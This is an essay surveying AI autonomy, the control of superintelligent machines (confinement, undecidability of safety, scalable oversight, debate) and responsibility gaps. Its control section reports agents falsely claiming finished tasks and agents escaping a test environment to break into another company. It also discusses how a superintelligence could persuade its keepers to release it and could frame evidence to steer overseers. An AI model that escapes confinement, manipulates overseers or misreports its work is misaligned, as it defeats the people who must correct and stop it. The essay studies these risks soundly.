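Moral reasoning would change a machine's final goal only if there were objective moral truths, a sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and knowing them was enough to make it act on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it, but concedes that his own argument is partly circular because it assumes that a stable final goal is possible. He credits Armstrong with a middle position, in which the goals of a self-revising machine might settle at one of several stable points. Designers could then steer towards a good one, but their choice would be limited to those points.

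Häggström's reply seems to me to answer the charge that the argument is ambiguous, since both claims can refer to the same kind of intelligence. It does not settle whether reasons alone can move an agent. Until somebody settles that, designers cannot count on a machine's intelligence to correct a bad goal. They also cannot count on a good goal to stay fixed, given Totschnig's point about meaning. Even a perfectly moral machine might not be safe for us. If the right thing to do were to create as much pleasure as possible, it might replace human beings with something that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

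### Levels and profiles

Most attempts to measure autonomy look at how people and machines share the work and leave these questions aside. Feng and colleagues grade an AI agent's autonomy by the role it leaves to its user, using the example of an agent that writes a report on the economic effects of AI.

| Level | The user is | Who plans the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An operator | The user plans, and the agent helps on request |
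| 2 | A collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it directly and takes on some of the work |
| 3 | A consultant | The agent plans, and revises the plan when the user comments |
| 4 | An approver | The agent shows its plan without asking for comments, and stops only when it is stuck or needs permission |
| 5 | An observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only watch the logs or switch it off |

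The same model with the same tools could work at any of these levels, so Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice developers make. Other schemes link it to ability. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), autonomy in an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues rises as a system's abilities become more general. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) uses one scale for what an agent can do and another for how much autonomy it may have, and sets a maximum level of autonomy for each level of ability.

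A system's autonomy level on paper may differ from its level in practice. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will stop paying attention and approve everything, which would make level 4 close to level 5.

Their proposed test also has a weakness. It starts the agent on a set of tasks without help, then adds human involvement until the agent succeeds often enough. A reckless agent that never asked for help and often failed would need a lot of involvement to pass, so the test would give it a low level of autonomy even though it would run unsupervised in everyday use.

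Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, replace the single ladder with four scores, each between 0 and 1.

| Kind of autonomy | What it measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | How independent the agent's beliefs are of its supervisor's | 1 minus the share of the information in its beliefs that the supervisor's beliefs also contain |
| Executive | How often it acts outside what a human would approve | 1 minus the probability that its action is one the human would approve |
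| Evaluative | How far its objective differs from the supervisor's | The distance between their rankings of outcomes, divided by the largest possible distance |
| Social | How much it contacts other agents unprompted | Messages it starts, divided by all its messages plus one |

An agent that sent 30 messages unprompted and 9 on instruction would have a social score of 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem about when people can still assign responsibility in full depends on the profile's epistemic and executive scores.

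The two schemes give different ratings to the coding agent that works alone for a day. It is at level 4 or 5 on the ladder because its user has almost nothing to do, but its executive score is close to 0 because the user would have approved nearly everything it did. The rule-breaking agent may be at the same level, but its executive score is higher. For anyone who has to answer for an agent's conduct, the difference in executive score matters more than how long the agent ran.

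The epistemic score gives odd results in simple cases. If a thermostat's reading counts as a belief, a thermostat in an empty house scores close to 1 because its owner does not know how warm the house is. The score depends on the supervisor's ignorance as much as on the machine. It is still useful, since a supervisor who knows little cannot foresee much.

The evaluative score comes closest to measuring goal autonomy, but it measures how much an agent's values differ from its supervisor's, not whether the agent chose them. Calculating it requires knowing how the agent ranks every outcome, which no one can yet determine from a trained model. Even with that information, a machine that reasoned its way to exactly its supervisor's values would score 0, while one whose programmer mistyped its goal might score close to 1.

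## Whether people can control a machine more intelligent than they are

Nobody can yet determine what a trained model values, so its makers have to rely on control, which means being able to know what it is doing, correct it and stop it. Suppose a machine more capable than any engineer runs a country's power grid and cuts off a town. The operators know what it is doing if they can tell whether the cut prevented a wider blackout or was a mistake. They can correct it if they can change how it weighs one town against the rest of the grid. They can stop it if they can take over the grid without causing a national blackout.

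Each part relies on the others. Operators who cannot tell a good decision from a bad one do not know when to use the switch. If the last people who could run the grid by hand retired years ago, the operators may not dare to use the switch at all.

### What superior intelligence does to each part

A machine more intelligent than its overseers is harder to check because they may not understand its work. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, expects that people will be unable to evaluate highly capable systems on high-stakes tasks. The machine may also make decisions faster than people can review them. Testing it beforehand helps only if it behaves the same way afterwards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on one of the company's leading models, warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. It also includes a section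 on the model's reasoning about how it will be graded.

People have to notice a machine's fault before they can correct it. The machine may also have reason to resist, if Bostrom is right that agents tend to protect their final goals. A correction also might not carry over to a successor. Chalmers imagines a crisis in which saving the world requires building a powerful successor at once, with no time to get its values right.

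People might not want to stop a superintelligent machine even if they could. Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science, argues in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* that ways of reversing course might exist, but that cheap superintelligence would bring advances that people would find very hard to give up. He adds that a superintelligence could by definition outfox us, and compares us to a dog that has never worked out how to keep its owner at home. Sceptics reply that anyone who argues "by definition" may be assuming the conclusion. That is a fair objection to the dog comparison, but people might still be unwilling to stop the machine. A country that had dismissed its grid engineers and relied on a machine to do their work would hesitate to switch it off, even if the machine were mediocre.

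The machine might also influence the people who decide, and a rule against lying would not fully prevent this. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the framing of truthful evidence affects how people interpret it, so an overseer could verify every statement and still adopt the interpretation the machine chose.

### Sealing a machine off

Chalmers considered confining the first advanced systems to a computer-simulated world, where they could act freely without affecting the real one. People would watch them in many situations and release them only if they proved benign. He called the ideal version, in which nothing gets out, the "leakproof singularity".

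Chalmers concluded that sealing a superintelligence inside a simulated world was impossible, or at least pointless. A system that has no effect on us is no use to us, and merely observing it lets information out. People would also be able to release it, and they would have good reasons to, because many of the benefits depend on giving it access to the world. A superintelligence that understood human psychology could work out how to persuade them to let it out. Refusing to talk to it would not be enough, since it could learn about people from their writings. Its keepers would have to stop information from getting in as well as out, and even the design of the simulated world would reveal something about the designers. Chalmers thought a superintelligence that wanted to leave would almost certainly find a way.

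He was more hopeful about earlier systems, which would be closer to the human level. People could observe them for a time, slow the simulation down to give themselves time to think, and then remove the barriers in stages. He doubted that people could simply switch the simulation off, because if the systems were conscious, that would be a form of genocide.

Developers have not followed this plan. Today's leading models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they start with the knowledge Chalmers wanted to withhold. The barriers have also failed against systems well short of superintelligence. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Chalmers's hope for the early stages therefore depends on better confinement than laboratories have achieved so far.

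### Whether a perfect test for harm could exist

Instead of sealing a machine off, people might test in advance whether it will do harm. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue that no such test can work in general. They rely on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever finish. Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can answer this correctly for every program. The argument runs:

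1. Suppose that a test can always tell whether running a program on an input will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input. Write a new program that runs T on that input in isolation and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people exactly when T finishes.
4. So by applying the test to the new program, we could find out whether T finishes, whatever T is.
5. Turing showed that this is impossible, so the test cannot exist.

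Alfonseca and colleagues add that a superintelligence could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. Containing it would therefore require the impossible test.

The proof is valid, but it rules out only a test that works for *all* programs. People can still prove some programs safe. For example, a program that prints the number 7 and stops is easy to check. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) conclude in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that engineers should build guarantees in from the start. If engineers start with components that provably have the desired property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it, they can construct infinitely many systems that have it too.

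One design by Melo and colleagues is a filter. A neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each output, so it always finishes. A second program, the judge, can then inspect the output and replace anything unacceptable with a harmless default. This guarantees acceptable outputs only if the judge correctly recognises unacceptable ones, and writing such a judge is most of the original problem. The guarantee can also fail when the network runs in a loop, as AI agents do, because the loop may never end and a series of acceptable steps may add up to an unacceptable result. Melo and colleagues therefore want every system to reach a final state within a limited number of steps. That would suit a machine that designs one bridge better than one that has to run a power grid indefinitely.

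Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to every non-trivial property of what a program computes, and Alfonseca and colleagues apply it to traits such as intelligence. Fox (2024) objects in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that the theorem does not in general settle whether a machine has a trait such as being moral or contained, so it may be possible to decide this.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the reply about restricted designs. Engineers already prove properties of restricted classes of programs, for example in train scheduling, but Alfonseca and colleagues thought such restrictions would prevent a machine from helping with epidemics, poverty or climate change. Their proof does not support this claim about usefulness. They also concede that people use smartphones every day without any proof that an app will not set off a nuclear war. It is an open question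 whether experience with ordinary programs is any guide to a superintelligence.

The objection is harder to sustain for machines that improve themselves. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that people may be able to verify one fixed system, but proves that no algorithm can tell, for every system that rewrites itself, whether it will still be safe after its next change. Having a second general AI supervise such a system raises the same question about the supervisor.

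This result, too, is about every possible system, so a laboratory could still accept only changes that came with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita classes such measures as sacrifices because each gives up some generality, speed or certainty. The dispute is then about how much developers must give up, and Vinge's point about competition applies because a developer that waits for proofs may lose to one that does not.

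### Checking work that one could not do

People often supervise others who know more than they do. A hospital board cannot perform surgery, but it can compare death rates, ask another surgeon for an opinion and dismiss a surgeon who does badly. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) traces this arrangement through management theory, in which a manager sets goals and limits beforehand and assesses the results afterwards. Economists who study delegation add reporting duties, which help a less informed employer notice when something has gone wrong.

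These arrangements work partly because the two sides are alike. A manager can ask a subordinate "do you see why this matters?" and learn something from the answer because they share similar training and unwritten habits. Baum and colleagues point out that an AI agent lacks this background and that talking to it may not change its behavior. The hospital's second surgeon is also independent of the first, whereas copies of one model share the same blind spots.

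A better reason for hope is that checking can be much easier than doing. It may take years to find a mathematical proof that a computer can check in minutes, and the check requires no trust in whoever found it. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes a similar approach for programs. People could not review every change a superintelligent system made, but they could approve a much shorter list of decisions and requirements, and machines could check the changes against it. The paper argues that authority need not follow capability, so an agent that predicts the consequences of a decision better than any engineer still has no right to make it. That principle seems sound, but it will protect people only if they get the requirements right.

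Many questions have no answer with a short proof. Suppose an AI system reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws the company broke. Its conclusion rests on many small judgements that nobody can reduce to arithmetic. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) examines when a weak checker can verify such work. Earlier results show that efficient checking is impossible in general. It becomes possible when the conclusion is robust, meaning that it would stay the same if a small share of the judgements changed.

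For example, if changing any 1 percent of the judgements would not change the conclusion, then more than 1 percent of the judgements behind a false conclusion must be false. A checker who examines 300 judgements at random then has about a 95 percent chance of finding a false one. The checker must return the system to a saved earlier state before each question so that it cannot adapt its answers to previous questions. In a trial that used an image classifier as the source of judgements, the checker typically needed about 76 judgements, even when the full computation required 67 million.

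The method would fail where a single fact decides the matter, such as one email that proves fraud among a hundred thousand innocent ones. It also requires the checker to already have full control of the machine that runs the system, so it cannot establish that control.

### Using machines to oversee machines

If people cannot check a powerful system, other AI systems might help them. In the best-known proposal, debate, two systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them. The theory of debate assumes that one system argues for the truth. Guan and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since oversight matters most when nobody knows which systems to trust.

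Debate between two AIs seems to be better than relying on a single adviser. In experiments summarised in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges were more accurate with two opposed AI advisers than with one that argued for the wrong answer half the time. When the adviser was human, many errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Most people who use AI today consult one system. However, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical.

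Another proposal is a chain of systems in which each oversees a slightly stronger one. Engels and colleagues tested oversight in four games, including debate and the detection of hidden flaws in code. According to *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), chains succeeded less than 52 percent of the time against systems rated 400 points above the first overseer on a chess-style scale. That lead is small compared with the gap between a person and a superintelligence.

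Experiments from 2026 suggest that machines are good overseers mainly where success is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI systems to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, such as deception and flattery. Public benchmarks already existed for each kind, and the best methods the systems found reduced all ten significantly.

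Judging research ideas has no such benchmark, so Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE*, built one from expert opinion. By Anthropic's account, an AI model wrote proposals for safety research and experienced researchers scored them. On 92 pairs of proposals the researchers felt confident about, a human expert would agree with the preferred choice about 77 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the best model and 50 percent for guessing. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had six models propose 415 small experiments and rank them. Many were worthwhile, but following their rankings did not clearly work better than running whichever experiment the models had written first. AI models also judged the results, so this finding depends on machine judgement too.

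Training may close part of the gap. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that the best ready-made AI judges matched scientists' preferences between ideas only 49 to 55 percent of the time. A model trained on the scientists' own ratings did about 14 percentage points better on average, and exceeded the 61 percent rate at which people agreed with each other. Machines can apparently learn some expert judgement from experts' ratings.

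### What people lose by handing over the research

Chan and colleagues warn that as people take less part in AI research, they will lose the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, think the volume of AI output will overwhelm human oversight long before the output is too difficult for experts to understand. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher said staff have little choice but to ask one copy of the company's model to read another's work. Yet Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading laboratory using the oversight protocols that academics have proposed, such as debate, in its real work.

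Skills can also fade or never develop. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and were not significantly faster on average. The developers were learning something new, so the result may not hold for experienced researchers. But it suggests that the next generation of overseers will know less if they learn by supervising machines.

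Bodkin and colleagues propose a test for this. An independent auditor would choose a piece of research, and the people responsible would have to explain it without AI assistance, as in the oral examination of a doctoral thesis. If they could not, work on it would stop until they could. They would need to understand the design thoroughly and the results well, but they would not have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can. The exemption is reasonable, but if a machine might have its own goals, people most need to know why it behaves as it does.

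### Setting the terms in advance

Baum and colleagues start from the problem of speed, using the example of an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If she approves every reply, she might as well write them herself, and if she only reads a weekly summary, she may miss what matters. Suppose the secretary declines many meetings, each for a sensible reason, but most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision. By the time she notices the pattern, a student may have gone weeks without help.

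Their answer is anticipatory oversight, in which she controls the agent mainly before it acts. She writes what they call a normative agenda, which sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the values it should weigh when no rule applies, and when it must hand a decision back to her. The agent then works alone. Afterwards she looks for patterns in its records, revises the agenda, perhaps by giving students priority, and repeats the process. She doesn't need to foresee everything, because in each round she discovers commitments she had never put into words.

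This is a realistic account of how to control a capable assistant, and it improves on approving actions one at a time. But it means people learn most of what the assistant did only afterward. That is acceptable when the assistant declines a meeting, but much less so when it runs a power grid, where the first mistake may do serious harm. Inspection also requires accurate records that a person can understand. Baum and colleagues cite a live test in which agents reported finishing tasks when the state of the system showed they had not.

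They also admit that agendas and inspection records could create an illusion of control, in which people fill in the documents but nobody directs the machine. Their framework makes such a failure easier to spot but cannot prevent it. If a high-risk system cannot meet their conditions, such as keeping records that its overseer can read, they say people should delay using it.

Their account covers one person supervising agents on her own behalf, and they leave for later work the cases in which agents negotiate with one another or an institution is in charge. AI research is moving towards those cases. Bodkin and colleagues quote the creator of Anthropic's coding agent, who describes a coming stage in which hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, most of them started by other AI systems, while people "steer by intent and monitor by exception".

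## Whether anyone is responsible for what an autonomous machine does

People who direct thousands of agents by stating broad aims will not choose most of what the agents do. When an agent causes harm, the person in charge can truthfully say that nobody ordered it, and often that nobody expected it. Philosophers have debated since 2004 whether anyone is then morally responsible.

### The argument from control

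With ordinary machines, Matthias explains, control passes from the maker to the operator through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. If someone burns down their own house while using a candle properly, they are responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because candles are not supposed to do that. His argument for a responsibility gap starts from this practice:

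1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely between alternatives.
2. The maker of a learning machine cannot predict what it will learn in use, and so does not control what it does as a result.
3. The operator does not control this either, because no manual can describe it.
4. Nobody else has control.
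5. So nobody is responsible for what the machine does as a result of its learning.

Suppose a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. We would not blame the technician, and society would bear the loss as an accident.

Now suppose the vehicle steers itself. It films the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and avoids ground that looks like the difficult stretches. It still falls into a hole. The operator gave no command, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle acted on what it had learned on Mars. The lift that learns, and strands an executive on the 34th floor, is a similar case, except that someone has suffered a loss and wants to know who is responsible.

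Having a person check every decision would often defeat the purpose of using the machine. Matthias describes a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places that have no experienced pathologist. Its makers designed it to risk false alarms rather than miss a cancer, so it will sometimes frighten healthy people. If a pathologist were there to check its results, nobody would need the system. Other machines have more information than their operators or act too quickly for them to supervise. Matthias thinks society will not give up such machines and so has to find a way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

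The maker's excuse is somewhat weaker for most of today's AI systems, because they do not change while in use. Makers cannot directly see what a system has learned in training, a problem Matthias also noticed, but they can test the finished model before release. Nobody could have tested how the lift would respond to a conference that had not yet been planned.

A more serious difficulty is that Matthias infers that the maker is not responsible for an act from the fact that the maker could not predict it. In a footnote, he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* such lifts without proper warnings. He treats this as a separate matter, but much of the later debate depends on it.

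### Weapons that choose their targets

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft directed by AI that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The aircraft is working properly, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

Sparrow considers the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine in turn. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted that risk. The more autonomous the weapon is, the less its choices reflect its programming. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

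Armies prefer to hold the officer responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, as they do when an artillery shell lands in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks this becomes unfair once the weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence but don't determine what it does. He rules out holding the machine responsible because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.

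Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make too many of their own decisions for their commanders to control them but do not understand enough to be responsible themselves. He expects machines to stay in this position for the foreseeable future. He also holds that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, since killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin. Using autonomous weapons would therefore be unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

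Sparrow argues that requiring a person to approve each attack would only postpone the problem. Battles are becoming too fast for human decisions, and an enemy can jam the radio link to the operator. A pilot who relies on a computer to tell friend from foe is also acting on a judgement for which someone else, or no one, is responsible.

The case for excusing the officer depends on what autonomy adds to unpredictability, which Sparrow admits remains "somewhat mysterious". If autonomy adds nothing, the officer has knowingly taken a risk, as a gunner does. Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers also seems to me to weaken his argument. We blame commanders who send children into battle, even though the commanders do not control each shot, and we might blame an officer who launches the weapon for the same reason.

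### Four gaps instead of one

Matthias and Sparrow are mainly concerned with blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that gaps can also arise in other kinds of responsibility.

- **Culpability**, or deserving blame for doing wrong. An automated car crashes after its driver, its manufacturer, several software companies and a traffic agency have all influenced its behaviour. The crash was avoidable, but each of them has a legitimate excuse.
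- **Moral accountability**, or being able to explain one's reasons to other people. A doctor relies on an AI system for a diagnosis and cannot tell the patient why the system reached it.
- **Public accountability**, or the duty of public bodies to explain their decisions to citizens. An American state uses a private company's software to decide who receives welfare benefits, and the company cannot or will not say why it made a mistake.
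- **Active responsibility**, or recognising and acting on one's duty to prevent harm. A technology manager sincerely believes that her job is to make people's lives more comfortable, and that any damage to their privacy is somebody else's concern.

These gaps need different remedies. Explaining the diagnosis more clearly would help the doctor and patient, but it would not make anyone culpable if the diagnosis were wrong. A law requiring companies to disclose how their software works might help the welfare claimant, but it would not persuade the manager to care about privacy.

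Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that responsibility gaps can arise without machines that learn. Large bureaucracies have always produced wrongs to which many people contributed a little, and AI adds more contributors and steps that nobody can explain. I think this is correct, which makes Matthias's gap less novel than he suggests and means that improving the technology would not close every gap.

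### The wish to punish someone

A victim may want compensation, and may also want a wrongdoer punished. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher thinks that insurance, or a rule that manufacturers must pay regardless of fault, could provide the compensation. Punishment is harder to arrange, because it is supposed to fall on someone who deserves it.

Danaher argues that people strongly want to punish whoever causes harm, and that robots will cause more of it as they take on more work. The robots will not deserve punishment, because they lack the necessary mental capacities. Their makers will often deserve none either, or too little to match the harm. If a robot kills someone and a hundred programmers each made a small and reasonable contribution to it, none of them deserves a punishment that fits a death. Danaher calls this mismatch between the desire to punish and what anyone deserves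 the retribution gap.

The psychological claim has some support. In experiments, people punish those who break a group's rules even when they lose something by doing so, and they base the punishment more on how much blame the offender deserves than on what would deter others. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. People in a city near Phoenix later threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation.

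Strict believers in retribution can reply that there is no gap, because nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. Danaher accepts this, but worries that people whose wish to punish is unsatisfied may find a scapegoat. Companies might also build human-looking robots to attract blame that the companies deserve. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) goes further and tries to undermine the intuitions that make people want retribution. Even if its argument is sound, people would probably still want retribution, so the danger of scapegoating would remain.

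### What the critics deny

The philosopher Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may occur but argues that they should not worry us much. He asks what bad consequences would follow, and whether the rules of war require someone to be responsible for every death. In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Champagne (2025) replies that we have good reason to avoid machines that make decisions as adults do but feel none of the consequences.

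Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller hold a similar view to Königs. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci report their argument, bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and we accept this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. We could do the same for machines if their makers reduced the risk of failure as far as the technology allowed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody yet knows what counts as reasonable precautions for AI. That is a strong objection for now, but engineers might in time develop standards for AI, as they did for bridges.

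Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. He argues that we can hold an AI system to account much as we do people, by imposing sanctions and correcting its behaviour until it improves. This would make machines safer, but correcting something differs from asking it to justify itself. When a dog bites someone, we correct the dog but still think its owner should answer for the bite.

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue that some harms caused by machines are nobody's fault, and that designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the rest. They think the real problem is control, because some machines impose more risk than is morally acceptable. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) similarly proposes replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two ideas, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

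I find this the most useful of the criticisms because it focuses on what people can do before the harm happens. But if people cannot control the machine, as the previous section suggested might be the case with a superintelligence, then calling the problem one of control does not make it any smaller.

Tigard and Matthias may disagree because they think about responsibility differently. *Responsibility gaps and technology* locates the problem in how we think about responsibility, not in advanced technology. One approach is to start from facts about people, such as whether they had control, and ask whether blame fits those facts. Another is to start from our practices of resenting, forgiving and demanding explanations, and treat being responsible as having a place in them. A gap is easy to find on the first view but easier to close on the second, since people can change their practices.

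### Taking responsibility for a machine

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest letting people take responsibility voluntarily. A person of high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does. The person would need no causal link to the robot's actions apart from this agreement.

If someone signed in advance to accept responsibility for a machine, everyone would know whom to hold responsible, and the signer would have a strong reason to be careful. Danaher considers a similar rule, under which a company's senior managers would answer for its robots as commanders answer for their troops. He thinks it might close the retribution gap, but warns that it can clash with our sense of what people deserve. Volunteering for punishment does not make someone guilty, so a court that let an innocent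 father go to prison in place of his son would be punishing the wrong man.

Maximilian Kiener avoids this difficulty by arguing that people can make themselves *answerable* for harm caused by an AI system, before or after it happens, without making themselves liable to blame and punishment. A hospital director might tell a patient's family, "I will answer for what this system did." She would then owe them an explanation, and perhaps an apology and a change in how the hospital works.

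This helps with moral accountability, though not with culpability, and it requires that the volunteer be able to explain what happened. If nobody understands why the system acted as it did, the director can say why the hospital bought it and what tests it passed, but she cannot tell the family why the patient died.

Trystan Goetze thinks some people already have a responsibility of this kind, whether or not they volunteer for it. A parent whose child breaks a neighbour's window will usually apologise and offer to pay, even though the parent is not to blame. The parent's relationship to the child makes the damage partly the parent's concern. Goetze calls this connection moral entanglement, and argues that people who develop computer systems are entangled with what their systems do.

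Sparrow used parents to make the opposite point, that responsibility for a child's acts ends when the child leaves home. The two views are compatible, because parents may feel bound to do something about a harm even when nobody could blame them for it. Moral entanglement seems to me a good account of how a decent engineer would respond. It is a less reliable basis for a whole industry, since it is unclear how much a programmer who wrote one part of a system in 2024 owes someone it harms in 2026.

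### A theorem about dividing responsibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga claim to have proved that above a certain level of autonomy, nobody can divide up responsibility acceptably. They call this the Accountability Incompleteness Theorem. It treats responsibility for an outcome as something people and machines share, and sets four conditions, or axioms:

- **Attributability:** only those whose actions affected the outcome can have a share.
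- **Foreseeability:** nobody's share can be larger than the probability of the outcome, given what they did and knew. Someone who could see only a 30 percent chance of it can bear at most 30 percent of the responsibility.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one share must be above some minimum, so that responsibility is not spread so thinly that it means nothing.
- **Completeness:** the shares must add up to 100 percent.

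The theorem applies to loops in which people and machines respond to one another. For example, a diagnostic program sends its findings to a program that recommends treatments, a physician reviews the recommendation, and the physician's corrections go back to the diagnostic program. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, so attributability gives everyone else a share of zero. The proof then runs:

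1. For each machine, multiply its executive autonomy (how often it acts outside what a human would approve) by its epistemic autonomy (how independent its beliefs are of its supervisor's). Call the smallest product in the loop Λ.
2. No member of the loop can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, because part of what the machines do rests on information that others lack.
3. By foreseeability, no member can have a share above 1 − Λ, so the shares of *n* members add up to at most *n* × (1 − Λ).
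4. By completeness, they must add up to 1. This is impossible if Λ is greater than 1 − 1/*n*.

Tibebu and Shemtaga call this threshold the Accountability Horizon. It is 0.5 for a loop of two, about 0.67 for a loop of three and 0.9 for a loop of ten. The proof does not use non-vacuity. The table covers the hospital loop and a financial trading system, each with a smallest loop of three. All the autonomy scores are invented.

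| | Hospital | Trading | Trading with more autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest product, Λ | 0.175 | 0.621 | 0.700 |
| Largest share any member can have | 0.825 | 0.379 | 0.300 |
| Largest possible total for three members | 2.475 | 1.137 | 0.900 |
| Responsibility left over | None | None | 10 percent |

The hospital result is less reassuring than it looks, because the theorem allows machines to hold shares of responsibility. The only physician in the loop can hold at most 82.5 percent, so at least 17.5 percent must fall on software. If software cannot be responsible, this case already has a responsibility gap, even though it is far below the threshold.

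Tibebu and Shemtaga also conclude that transparency and audits cannot remove the impossibility while autonomy stays the same. This is true partly because, under their definition of autonomy, a machine's epistemic score falls when a supervisor learns more of what the machine knows, and the system may then drop below the threshold.

### Which axiom to reject

Foreseeability is the axiom to reject, because it treats the probability of a harm as a limit on responsibility for it. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger. If the stranger dies, the man is wholly responsible. But he could foresee the death with a probability of only one in six, so the axiom limits his share of the responsibility to a sixth, and nobody else can be held responsible for the rest.

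This example contains neither a machine nor a loop, yet Tibebu and Shemtaga say that responsibility can always be divided fully where there are no loops between people and machines. To prove this below the threshold, they assume that everyone's foresight adds up to at least 1, and the gunman's does not. The axioms therefore conflict in ordinary cases of recklessness, which suggests that the trouble comes from the axioms rather than from autonomous machines.

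Step 2 of the proof also looks mistaken. Tibebu and Shemtaga infer that people who know little about what the machines are doing must give the outcome a low probability, but a supervisor who cannot predict any single trade may know from experience that systems of this kind cause a crash in nine years out of ten. They tested their result on 3,000 simulated systems, but they calculated the shares in these tests from the same formulas, so the tests could not have revealed either problem.

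A better condition would be that someone foresaw a serious risk and lacked a good enough reason for taking it. Such a person could be fully responsible for an unlikely harm. But this condition gives no neat threshold, because it depends on judgements about which reasons are good enough.

A critic could instead reject completeness because some harms are accidents, like the loss of the remote-controlled vehicle on Mars. Tibebu and Shemtaga reply that unassigned responsibility looks just like a failure to find out who was responsible. They calculate that requiring only part of the responsibility to be assigned moves the threshold but does not remove it. With three members and 60 percent assigned, for example, it rises from 0.67 to 0.8. Rejecting completeness is sensible for real accidents, but in the revolver case it would let the man escape most of the blame.

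### Whether joint responsibility escapes it

Perhaps the members of a loop could be responsible together for what none of them is responsible for alone. Tibebu and Shemtaga consider limiting the group's total share of responsibility by what the group can foresee when its members pool their information. They report that the impossibility remains, but at a higher threshold. They also say that it disappears if a share requires only that the group as a whole affected the outcome, which they think some African and Confucian traditions would allow.

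That second claim does not follow from their assumptions. They assume that anyone who had no effect on an outcome also had no foresight of it. Foreseeability would therefore still give outsiders no share of the responsibility, and the members of the loop still could not take on the full amount. Joint responsibility avoids the theorem's conclusion only if the group itself bears the responsibility and foreseeability no longer limits each member separately.

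*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) illustrates an older difficulty with group responsibility using three factories. Each has 20 kilograms of a pollutant, and 15 kilograms is enough to kill the fish in a river. The factories decide in turn whether to dump their pollutant, each knowing what the earlier ones did. The first does not, and the other two do.

Jiang and Naumov hold someone responsible for a harm only if that person could have prevented it whatever others did. The second factory could not have saved the fish alone, because the third might still have dumped its pollutant, and the third could not because the second had already dumped its own. Together they could have saved the fish, so we can blame them as a group, but each can then blame the other.

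To solve this, Jiang and Naumov ask who is responsible for the gap, meaning the fact that nobody is responsible. If the second factory had held back, the fish's survival would have depended entirely on the third, which would have been responsible if they died. So the second factory is responsible for the gap. Jiang and Naumov prove that when any number of agents each act once in a fixed order, this kind of reasoning always eventually finds someone responsible.

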